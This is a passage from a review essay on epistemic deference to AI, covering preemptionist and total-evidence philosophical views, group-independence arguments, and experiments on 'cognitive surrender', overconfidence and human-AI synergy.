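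Mizrahi rejects this on two grounds. One is that language models are "bullshit machines". In philosophy, bullshit is talk produced without regard for whether it is true. Hauswald asked in reply why there should not be reliable bullshit machines, and Mizrahi answered in 2026 that there could be none if bullshitting is not a process that tends to produce truths. But researchers can test whether a system's outputs tend to be true. If a model answers 95% of a set of medical questions correctly, the process behind its answers does tend to produce truths about such questions. A patient then has the same reasons to believe the model whether or not we call it a bullshit machine.

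Mizrahi's other reason is that AI systems cannot take responsibility for what they output. Sparrow et al. (2025) make a related argument in *The Testimony Gap*, that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. A hospital that validates a diagnostic tool and answers for the tool's errors would seem to meet this condition, but a user who asks a general chat assistant about a rash may find that nobody accepts responsibility for the answer. Accountability also partly substitutes for a track record, because people who must answer for their mistakes have a reason to be careful. This matters most when one cannot see how often they have been right.

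Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI can have genuine expertise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual character of the knower. According to *New Publication*, a summary by Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar critic that the comparison with experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They suggest that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

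Hauswald's definition is enough for a person deciding whether to believe an answer, because what counts then is reliability, but a person who wants to understand the answer needs more. Jäger describes "Socratic" authorities, such as good teachers, who may not have the answer but help others see which of their own reasons are good. Whether an AI can do this is a separate question from how often it is right.

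### Should the AI's answer replace one's own reasons?

Someone who accepts a source as an authority still has to decide what to do with their own reasons for belief. Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* shaped the debate, holds that the authority's belief replaces those reasons rather than adding to them. Philosophers call this view preemptionism. Zagzebski adapted it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought the commands of a legitimate government replace citizens' own reasons in a similar way.

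Their main argument appeals to the authority's track record. Spelled out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. On questions of a certain kind, the authority is right more often than the person.
2. A person who adopts every one of the authority's answers will be right as often as the authority.
3. A person who weighs those answers against their own reasons will sometimes reach a different conclusion.
4. These departures will be wrong more often than right, and will lower the person's accuracy.
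5. A person who wants to be right should therefore let the authority's answer replace their own reasons.

The fourth step does not follow from the first, because an authority that is better on average may still be worse in the particular cases where the person departs from it. Someone who departed only when they had an unusually good reason could do better than the authority. This is how the rational benchmark in Guo and colleagues' framework can exceed the score from always following the AI.

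Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out an AI version of preemptionism to argue against it. An AI in a narrow field can be more accurate than any human expert. It does not tire, its results are easier to reproduce, and it can improve faster than a person. Lange adds that it works without social or economic pressures, though the companies that build and sell AI do face them.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, offers an argument that does not depend on averages. He imagines a pupil called Sara who learns that, according to Einstein, two events are not always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests that this is wrong. If she weighs that experience against Einstein's word, she will end up a little less confident than he is. But Einstein knew all about everyday experience and was better at reasoning about physics, so the gap between her confidence and his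 is most likely a mistake. The general argument has two premises:

1. If a layperson adds evidence that the expert has already considered to the expert's judgement, the result will differ from the expert's judgement.
2. A result that differs for this reason is most likely irrational.

Adding such evidence therefore most likely leads to an irrational result. For example, a person can count the same evidence twice, once in the expert's judgement and again in their own. Grundmann compares Sara to someone who sees objects that look red and then learns that a red light is shining on them. However vivid the redness, it is no longer evidence of the objects' colour.

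Grundmann's argument is narrower than Zagzebski's. He applies it only when the layperson has no reason to think that they have evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. He thinks these exceptions are unusual with human experts, but the first may be common with AI. A program that reads a scan has not examined the patient, and people who ask a chat assistant a question usually leave out most of what they know about their situation.

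### Objections, replies and a rival view

Critics of preemptionism object that authorities do not know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated a route that began at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining, and Bocheński followed. Nothing in the story suggests that the instructor had considered the trainee's reasons, which may have been good. Lange thinks that AI makes such uncritical deference more likely, because users who have seen a system perform well may assume that it has already considered their reasons.

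Grundmann can reply that evidence the authority has not considered still counts. This reply weakens preemptionism, though, because users then have to judge what the AI's answer took into account. Someone who wrongly assumes that the answer accounted for their other medication will discard a reason that should have counted.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises a second objection, that preemptionism entrenches bad authorities. A person brought up among extremists will probably choose extremist authorities, and will then have to set aside the reasons that might have led them to doubt. Jäger replies that extremist leaders do not qualify if an authority must really be better placed, but he admits that this does not help the people who believe in them. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI, because automated systems also shape what their users read and do not show the hesitation, inconsistency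 and visible reasoning by which people detect a poor expert. This description fits a scan-reading program better than a current chat assistant, which often expresses doubt and writes out its reasons. Those signs help only if they reflect how likely the answer is to be right.

Preemptionism also seems to require people to give up good grounds for their beliefs. A doctor with sound reasons for a diagnosis would have to base it on the AI's verdict instead, even when the two agree. If the AI gives no reasons, the doctor ends up with a correct diagnosis but doesn't know why it is correct. Among preemptionists, Zagzebski replies that replacing the old reasons does not mean ignoring them, and Grundmann replies that the person still has them but may not use them to settle this question. Jäger doubts whether people can keep a good reason in mind without using it. Even if they can, a medical student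 who wants to learn from the AI needs to compare its reasons with their own.

Some answers strike the user as absurd. Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and she allows the patient to stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann objects that she cannot consistently allow this on medical grounds, because the patient's medical reasons can no longer count against the doctor. The patient can still appeal to reasons from outside medicine, such as the fact that nobody could physically swallow so many pills. Likewise, if five friends share a bill of €242 and one of them calculates that each owes €450, the others can reject the answer just by noticing that a share cannot exceed the total.

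Grundmann also warns that true answers can seem absurd. Adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator would leave a gap of 1.9 metres (12 divided by 2π) between rope and ground all the way round, though most people expect almost none. As AI systems come to draw on more knowledge than their users have, a growing share of the answers that seem absurd may be true, and users who reject every surprising answer would miss much of what they could learn from the AI.

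Lange himself proposes a total-evidence view, in which the AI's answer is one weighty reason among the user's others. He turns this into the rule that users should defer to an AI that has earned its authority unless one of four conditions holds. The last column of the table shows that a preemptionist such as Grundmann could accept much of each condition.

| Lange's condition for withholding deference | Example | Could a preemptionist agree? |
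|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the AI's validated domain | A tool tested on adults reads a child's scan | Yes, because authority covers only its own domain |
| Evidence suggests bias or recurring errors | An audit finds that it misses one type of tumour | Yes, if the evidence is more than the user's own disagreement |
| A comparably reliable source disagrees | Two validated tools give different diagnoses | Yes, because disagreement among authorities is evidence about them |
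| The user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider | The patient mentions a recent fall | Yes, because the argument covers only evidence that the authority has considered |

If none of the conditions holds, Lange's rule is to defer, which in practice is hard to distinguish from preemption. But the rule differs from weighing all one's evidence. For example, a doctor who has seen exactly what the AI saw but reads it differently has no new evidence, so under Lange's rule the doctor should defer. A strict total-evidence view would still give the doctor's own reading some weight.

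Lange thinks few AI systems qualify as authorities yet, though some validated medical imaging tools come close. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions holds. As of late 2026, accuracy is the easiest of these requirements to meet in many fields. Users of a highly accurate system may still be unable to tell when they are using it outside the domain in which it was tested.

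### A doctor who disagrees

The difference between the two views is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two equally common diagnoses. The doctor is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 patients they would give the following results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 630 | 70 |
| Doctor wrong | 270 | 30 |

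The doctor and the AI disagree about 340 patients, and the AI is right about 270 of these, or 79%. They agree about the other 660, and are right about 630, or 95%. A preemptionist who sets the doctor's opinion aside would put the AI's chance of being right at 90% in every case. That is correct as an average over all 1,000 patients, but too high when the two disagree and too low when they agree. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz similarly give a formal argument in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption* that preemption is false on reasonable assumptions about reliability.

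Under both views, the doctor should accept the AI's diagnosis in all 340 disagreements, so a doctor who follows either view will be right 90% of the time. The views differ on when to check the diagnosis. Suppose a further test would settle it, and the test's cost is 15% of the harm done by a wrong diagnosis. On the total-evidence view, the test is worth ordering when the doctor and the AI disagree, because the risk of error is then 21%, but not when they agree, because the risk is then 5%. A preemptionist puts the risk at 10% in every case and so never orders the test. Testing the 340 disputed cases would catch 70 of the AI's 100 errors, while testing 340 patients at random would catch about 34.

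Now suppose the doctor is 95% sure in one of these disagreements, and is right in 95% of the cases in which they feel that sure. The chance that the doctor is right is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.68

The total-evidence view therefore gives the doctor a 68% chance of being right, while preemption still favours the AI at 90%. The 68% figure depends heavily on the doctor's confidence being accurate. With even odds and independent errors, the doctor should prevail only if they are right more than 90% of the time when they feel this sure. If doctors who feel 95% sure are in fact right 80% of the time, the doctor's chance falls to 31%. It also falls if the cases that make doctors confident are easy for the AI too. If the AI is right in 99% of such cases, the doctor's chance is 16%, even when their 95% confidence is accurate.

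The example also assumes independence, which matters even more. Consider a second doctor who is also right 70% of the time but disagrees with the AI in a quarter of cases, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Over 1,000 patients, this doctor disagrees 250 times, and the AI is right in 225 of those cases, or 90%, as the preemptionist says. The doctor's disagreement is then no reason to order a test. Grundmann's argument describes this second doctor, who adds nothing to what the AI has already considered, while his critics have the first doctor in mind.

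A hospital could find out which doctor it employs by counting in its records how often the AI turns out to be right when the two disagree. When the British mammogram readers described earlier worked alone, they caught most of the cancers that the AI had missed. If they would have recalled a much smaller share of the healthy women whom the AI had cleared, their disagreement with it was informative. They would have had to record their opinion before seeing the AI's, because they caught far fewer of those cancers with its help.

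The even odds also matter. When a disease is rare, most of an accurate AI's positive results can be false, like the cockpit alarms described earlier. Neither view of deference justifies reading "90% accurate" as "90% likely to be right this time".

### When many people ask the same system

A group can do worse even when every member defers sensibly. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) showed how this can happen in science. Suppose 100 researchers can choose between two methods of solving a problem. If all of them use the more promising method, it has a 70% chance of success. If only 80 use it, its chance falls to 68%, and the other 20 have a 30% chance with the second method. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.32 × 0.70), or about 78%. The community therefore does better when some members work on the method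 they all consider less promising.

Kitcher argued that scientists who want credit for a discovery may spread out this way, because the less crowded method gives each a better chance of being first. If all 100 asked the same AI which method was more promising and acted on the answer, they would all choose the first method. The AI's answer would be correct, and the researchers would be right to believe it, but they would be wrong to assume that each of them should therefore work on the better method. An AI with information on how many people were using each method could give different researchers different advice.

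A similar problem affects groups that vote. Under the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each voter has a better than even chance of being right and errs independently. If 101 such voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one AI instead, the majority is right exactly as often as the AI. Copying an AI that is right 90% of the time would therefore make each voter more accurate but lower the majority's accuracy from about 98% to 90%.

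Even a minority of copiers can make the group's majority less reliable. If 21 of the 101 people copy this AI and the other 80 think for themselves, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Copying counts the AI's one opinion 21 times, so when the AI is wrong, at least 51 of the other 80 people must be right to outvote the copiers. The group would do best to consult the AI once and give its answer the weight of about five people.

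But the members of real groups were never as independent as the theorem requires, because people read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks. Suppose each person is right 65% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 15% of the time on the tenth because of widely shared misinformation. Each person is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is now right only about 90% of the time, no better than if everyone had copied the AI. So how much a group loses by consulting one system depends on how varied its sources were before.

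Checking an answer with several AI systems may not provide much independent confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

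*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* raises a further problem with using AI to filter misinformation for a whole society. To know that the AI's selection is reliable, its designers have to know that the claims it removes are misinformation, and to know that, they have to trust the selection. They can test only a small sample of its decisions. Following expert consensus does not fully solve the problem, because consensus changes and is weakest on the hard questions. The paper favors a system in which many people pass expert knowledge on to the public and contest one another's claims, with AI as just one more participant. This fits the arithmetic of the jury, provided that these human intermediaries have sources of their own. If they all consult the same AI before arguing, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

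### Do people's ideas become more alike?

Experiments on creative work suggest that shared AI use reduces variety. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some wrote alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, with the largest gains among the less creative writers. But those stories were more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from using the AI while the stories become less varied overall.

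Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found the same pattern in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), a reanalysis of earlier experiments. In one experiment, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and several who had used ChatGPT independently chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Newer and more varied models do not necessarily help. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave many models the same open-ended requests. When 25 of them wrote metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river or a weaver.

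The effect may reach beyond the laboratory. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites research indicating that language models are changing the words people choose, and an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of recent American news articles. The paper warns of "epistemic drift" if such systems are poorly aligned with human standards of knowledge.

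None of these experiments measured whether groups became less accurate. When a question has one right answer, it is good for people to converge on it. Stories and toys have no right answer, so similarity there is a loss of variety, not an error. Variety matters most in cases like Kitcher's, where nobody yet knows which approach will work. Creative tasks are closer to that situation than diagnosis is, but the experiments do not show that scientists who consult AI have stopped pursuing unpopular methods. Part of the effect may come from giving everyone ideas from the same source in the same way. A system designed to give different people different starting points might avoid it.

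### Should people keep the last word?

Some proposals reserve part of the work for humans. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models' outputs are not knowledge, because the models do not reflect on and regulate their own thinking, hold to a claim under pressure, or commit themselves to standards. It grants that they are good at recognising patterns and developing hypotheses. It therefore recommends dividing epistemic labour, with AI as a "Knowledge-Building Partner" that supports inquiry without claiming authority, while people keep reflective control. Lange argues that, even leaving aside responsibility and autonomy, there is a reason for human oversight, because somebody has to notice when an AI is outside its domain or in conflict with another authority.

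The case against reserving this role for people starts from Hardwig's point that thinking for oneself can make one's beliefs worse. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person who chose when to follow the AI would have done better by always following it. Human oversight helps if people can tell which answers to doubt, and calling their role "reflective control" does not give them that ability. The argument for reserving the role also relies on limits of current models that may not last. If a future system checks its own reasoning better than its users do, users will need another reason to keep making the final decision, such as accountability or the value of understanding what they believe.

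Marchal and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define an epistemic AI agent by what it does, leaving aside whether AI has beliefs. Such an agent pursues goals, such as acquiring knowledge, without continuous human input, and it changes the information that other people rely on. An AI that designs and runs its own experiments would qualify, as would one that reorganises an archive, changing what later readers can find. They propose three requirements for these agents: demonstrated competence, falsifiability, and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. They also propose technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" intended to protect human resilience.

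A patient can decide whether to believe a diagnosis by asking whether the AI is competent. That test is less useful for the 101 voters, whose majority was more reliable than a competent AI because they did not all depend on it. Protecting some places where people work without AI could preserve that independence, but the people there would be right less often. In the voting example, those who think for themselves are right 60% of the time and could be right 90% of the time by copying the AI. A group that wants independent opinions has to give people a reason to keep forming them, or ask for them before showing people the AI's answer.

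## Cognitive surrender and misplaced confidence

People can contribute an independent opinion to a group only if they form one before adopting the AI's. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) study what happens when they don't, and define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. For example, a couple might ask a chatbot whether to fix their mortgage rate and sign the contract it recommends without comparing rates or considering how long they will keep the house.

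In cognitive offloading, the person still judges the result. An engineer who has an AI calculate the thickness of a beam, then considers whether the figure is plausible, has offloaded only the arithmetic. Shaw and Nave use "automation bias" to refer to particular errors, such as when Skitka's students followed a monitoring aid's wrong instructions even though they could see accurate gauges. People can surrender without making any error if the AI happens to be right. Deference is justified when a person has good reason to think the source is more reliable than they are, as when a patient accepts a scan reading from a tool that the hospital has tested against its own radiologists.

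Someone can surrender to an answer, accepting it with little thought, and still be justified if they have good reasons to trust its source. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when a system is statistically superior, much as preemptionists recommend deferring to a real authority. They worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

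### A third system of thought?

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, a division that Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. This division helps explain why people get certain simple problems wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. With a little deliberation, they could see that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

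Shaw and Nave argue that this picture wrongly assumes all thinking happens inside the brain. They add a System 3, artificial cognition, which is external, automated, driven by data, and responsive to what the user does. Someone who offloads the bat-and-ball problem might ask a chatbot to set up the equation and then check its work. Someone who surrenders reads the problem, perhaps has a passing hunch, and enters whatever the chatbot answers. Shaw and Nave use the term autopilot for when a person pastes in the problem without reading it. System 3 can also make people think harder, for instance when its answer looks odd enough to check.

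An answer key or a clever friend is also outside the brain and can replace a person's own reasoning. To show that AI is a distinct system, researchers would at least have to compare it with such sources, which Shaw and Nave did not do. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made one such comparison in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed reasoning questions with either GPT-5 or another person, and the researchers told each adviser which answer to argue for. Participants ended up choosing GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. GPT-5 also wrote messages about four times as long and used far more mathematics, so it may have been better at explaining. The comparison shows a difference in degree, which is not enough to establish a third system. However, Shaw and Nave's experimental results do not depend on the theory.

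### Three experiments with a chatbot that was secretly wrong

The experiments involved 1,372 people and seven problems of the bat-and-ball type, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Participants with access to AI had a ChatGPT window (running GPT-4o) beside each problem, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation.

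In Study 1, run in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened on a little over half of the problems. People working alone answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including problems on which they didn't open it. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong answers.

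Study 2 tested the effect of time pressure on 485 people, about half of whom had 30 seconds for each problem. Each participant also answered one problem without the chatbot. On that problem, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave had expected people in a hurry to rely on the AI more, but people with the time limit opened the chatbot about as often as those without one.

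In Study 3, Shaw and Nave paid about half of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with entry into a $20 lottery, and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. These participants overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

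When the chatbot was wrong, incentives and feedback raised accuracy from 30.7% to 45.5%. But they raised accuracy on the unaided problem more, from 42.4% to 64.2%. With incentives and feedback, people were therefore about 19 percentage points less accurate with a wrong chatbot than when working alone, compared with 12 points in the control group. These gaps are rough because each participant solved only one problem unaided.

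In Study 1, the odds of following a wrong answer were more than three times as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI. The odds were about three-quarters lower for people who scored one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably less likely to follow it.

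### Surrender or reasonable trust?

Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that it was "pretty shocking" how readily people surrendered. Across all three studies, people who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender. But those people did not necessarily skip the thinking, since someone may have worked out a wrong answer such as "10 cents" unaided and then found that the chatbot agreed. The researchers did not record answers before people opened the chatbot, and its wrong answers were the same ones that tempt people working alone.

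The figures from Study 1 allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people opened it on 52.8% of the problems where it was wrong. Assuming it had no effect when they left it closed, it led them to miss a problem they would have got right in about 27 of every 100 cases in which they opened it (14.3 / 0.528). They followed its answer in about 80 of those 100 cases. In roughly two-thirds of the cases that count as surrender, then, the person may still have surrendered but would have got the problem wrong anyway.

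Having the chatbot was also slightly better than not having it, on average, in every group except the one with incentives and feedback.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct with AI available, right and wrong answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 51.3% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per problem | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, control | 42.4% | 49.6% |
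| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

This happened although the chatbot was wrong half the time, far more often than ChatGPT users would have expected. Someone who solves 46% of such problems alone, and can't tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong, does better by following a chatbot that is right half the time. Appropriate reliance depends on the information available at the time, so by that standard much of this behaviour looks sensible.

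The best argument for Shaw and Nave's view is that people could have told which answers were wrong. Checking the bat-and-ball answer takes one addition. Incentives and feedback doubled the rate at which people overrode wrong answers, so many in the control group could presumably have caught errors they let through. Someone who thinks the participants' trust was reasonable can reply that the control group earned nothing for being right, and so had little reason to check. The individual differences do not settle the matter either, because people who believe an AI is accurate have reason to follow it, and people who are good at such problems have reason to rely on their own answers.

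One way to separate surrender from reasonable trust is to show people the AI's mistakes. If they follow it because they think it is accurate, they should follow it less once they learn that it isn't. Shaw and Nave present Study 3 as such a test. Feedback combined with incentives reduced deference, but participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers, and Shaw and Nave conclude that surrender persists.

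Participants saw too few mistakes for this to be decisive, though. The chatbot was available on six problems, so someone who opened it on half of them saw three of its answers, of which perhaps two were wrong. If their earlier experience of ChatGPT amounted to seeing it solve nine out of ten such problems, they have now seen it solve 10 out of 13, or 77%, which is still better than the 64% that people with incentives and feedback managed alone. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* points out that a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than this kind of calculation would justify, as happened with Dietvorst's forecasters. If anything, Study 3's participants were slower to abandon the AI than that research would predict.

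No direct replication or detailed published critique of the three experiments seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether an AI's human-like features cause surrender. Other researchers have run new experiments on the underlying question.

### What people do when they learn that the AI is wrong

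Jones and colleagues gave participants a much clearer signal than Study 3 did. People answered 30 tricky two-option questions, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some participants the model was right in all of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. In the fifth conversation of one experiment, the model argued against the participant's most confident correct answer (95% confidence on average).

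| | Model right in the first four conversations | Model wrong in the first four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer each time | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

With feedback, four conversations were enough to make a large difference to people's trust. Without it, they trusted a model that had always been wrong about as much as one that had always been right (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). In the other experiments, participants' trust was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had predicted that it would start low and grow as the model proved reliable. One would expect this pattern from people who reasonably assume that an AI is usually right, but it leaves them vulnerable to its errors when nobody tells them the correct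 answer.

The same experiment suggests that people do consider what the AI tells them. A one-line message stating the model's answer persuaded 17% of the participants who saw only that, while a conversation with the model persuaded 42%. If people adopted AI answers without any scrutiny, the one-line message should have worked about as well as the conversation. But people were not very good at detecting falsehoods. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the model was only about one percentage point more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. Among people who were 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points. The model was told to persuade and allowed to lie, so these conversations were harder to resist than an ordinary mistake would be.

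Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, acknowledge that following AI is usually rational, and tried to get around this by asking questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and were free to decline. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. When nothing was at stake, people with AI access got 9.2% of the answers right, compared with 27.5% for people without it.

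In some of the experiments, people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. With these stakes, they asked for the AI's advice less often and gave more correct answers, but they still seldom said they didn't know. In one such experiment, they declined to answer 8% of the questions with AI and 41% without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. With those stakes, answering is worthwhile whenever an answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and people who had just received a specific answer from an AI had some reason to think it was probably right. Newer models the researchers tried often got the same questions right, except for the hardest one.

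Reasonable trust explains most of this behaviour. People rely on AI more when they know less, and rely on it less when they have money at stake or see it fail. But reasonable trust does not fully explain why they so rarely look for errors they could find themselves, and "surrender" seems a fair word for that.

### Confidence in answers that came from an AI

People decide whether to check an answer partly by how sure they feel, so it matters whether AI makes them too sure. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, and people without it at 65.3. Average accuracy was also 5.5 points higher with the chatbot, which matches about half of the 11.7-point rise in confidence. If one reads the confidence scale as the percentage of answers people expected to get right, both groups were overconfident, by about 20 points without the chatbot and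 about 26 with it. Confidence was not reliably lower among people whose chatbot happened to be wrong more often.

Participants in Study 3 rated their confidence after each problem, before any feedback, and averaged 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it. This rise was close to the improvement in accuracy. But participants were equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong, although their accuracy was 74.4% when it was right and 37.7% when it was wrong. Their ratings still somewhat predicted whether they were correct, since an answer rated 10 points higher had 22% greater odds of being correct.

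When the AI is mostly wrong or argues for falsehoods, people's confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people's confidence in their answers to the final question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. In one of the film experiments, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) examined how well people judge their own performance on a whole task. In the study, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), their scores were about three points higher with AI, but they overestimated them by about four. As Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* explains, the people who do worst on a test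 usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. This pattern flattened out when people used AI, possibly because skill at logic is less useful for judging a score when the AI does much of the work. Knowing more about AI did not keep people from overestimating themselves. In a summary of the study, Boyes (2025) notes that AI-literate users tended to trust its output too much.

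*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a larger experiment, found no such effect on people's predictions of their own test scores. Its 704 participants took a final test after working under one of five conditions, with or without AI. All five groups slightly underestimated their scores on average, by 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 with AI alone, where the largest possible error was six points. The differences among the groups were not statistically significant. People with AI alone were also about as good as people without it at giving their right answers higher confidence ratings than their wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% of the time with AI alone and 75% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

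These results are compatible if AI makes it harder for people to judge work done jointly with it but does not much distort how they see their own ability. Someone can know how good they are at logic and still have little idea whether the answer they just accepted is right. If so, help with judging particular answers would be more useful than a general warning against overconfidence. Shaw and Nave suggest that displaying the AI's uncertainty might help people make those judgments.

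### Losing and regaining judgement

All of these experiments used separate questions, so accepting a bad answer to one did not make the next one harder, as it can in a long project. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 students on a software architecture course at the University of Victoria. In teams of four or five, they spent a semester designing and building a web application and were encouraged to use AI. The researchers ran three surveys during the project and four focus groups after its final phase.

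Some students described letting the AI decide the overall structure of their program and later accepting code they could no longer evaluate. They became stuck in a program they had created but did not understand, which made them rely on the AI even more. One student called it an "intelligent gaslighter". These students felt ashamed of needing the AI, frustrated when its mistakes held them up, and disconnected from their work.

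Any one of these decisions may have been reasonable. If the AI knows an unfamiliar technology better than the student, its design will probably be better than the student's. But judging its next suggestion requires understanding the code it has already written, so a series of reasonable decisions can leave the student unable to judge the AI's suggestions. An experiment that scores each answer separately would miss this effect.

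Students who kept or regained their judgement relied on knowledge of software engineering, which some already had and others acquired after realising they lacked it. They also changed how they worked, starting a new chat when the AI went off track, having it work in small steps that they could test, editing its plans before it wrote any code, and asking it to explain the code it produced. Their accounts suggest that relaxed deadlines and teaching on how to work with AI helped them do this. Cassee and colleagues identify three pressures towards surrender: unfamiliar technology, deadlines outside the students' control, and an expectation that they would use AI. They point out that junior developers face the same pressures at work.

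The study had no comparison group, and students who build a large application with unfamiliar tools may well get stuck without AI too. Still, it suggests that questionnaires can miss surrender. The fixed-choice survey questions did not detect it, and the researchers learned of it only when students described their experience in their own words.

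## Whether people and AI do better together

Someone who keeps their own judgement while using an AI may still do no better than the AI would alone. Researchers therefore use two standards. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person would alone, and synergy means that the two together do better than either would alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference between augmentation and synergy with an experiment that used equally accurate AI for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was right 73% of the time by itself. This was augmentation, because the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but not synergy, because anyone who only wanted accurate verdicts would have done better to use the AI alone. When people classified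 pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, but people with the AI reached 90%, which is both augmentation and synergy.

Synergy requires the person and the AI to make mistakes on different cases. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on about 95% of the bird pictures (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). If people also get wrong every review that the AI gets wrong, the figure for reviews falls to the AI's 73%, and adding a person can't improve on the AI alone.

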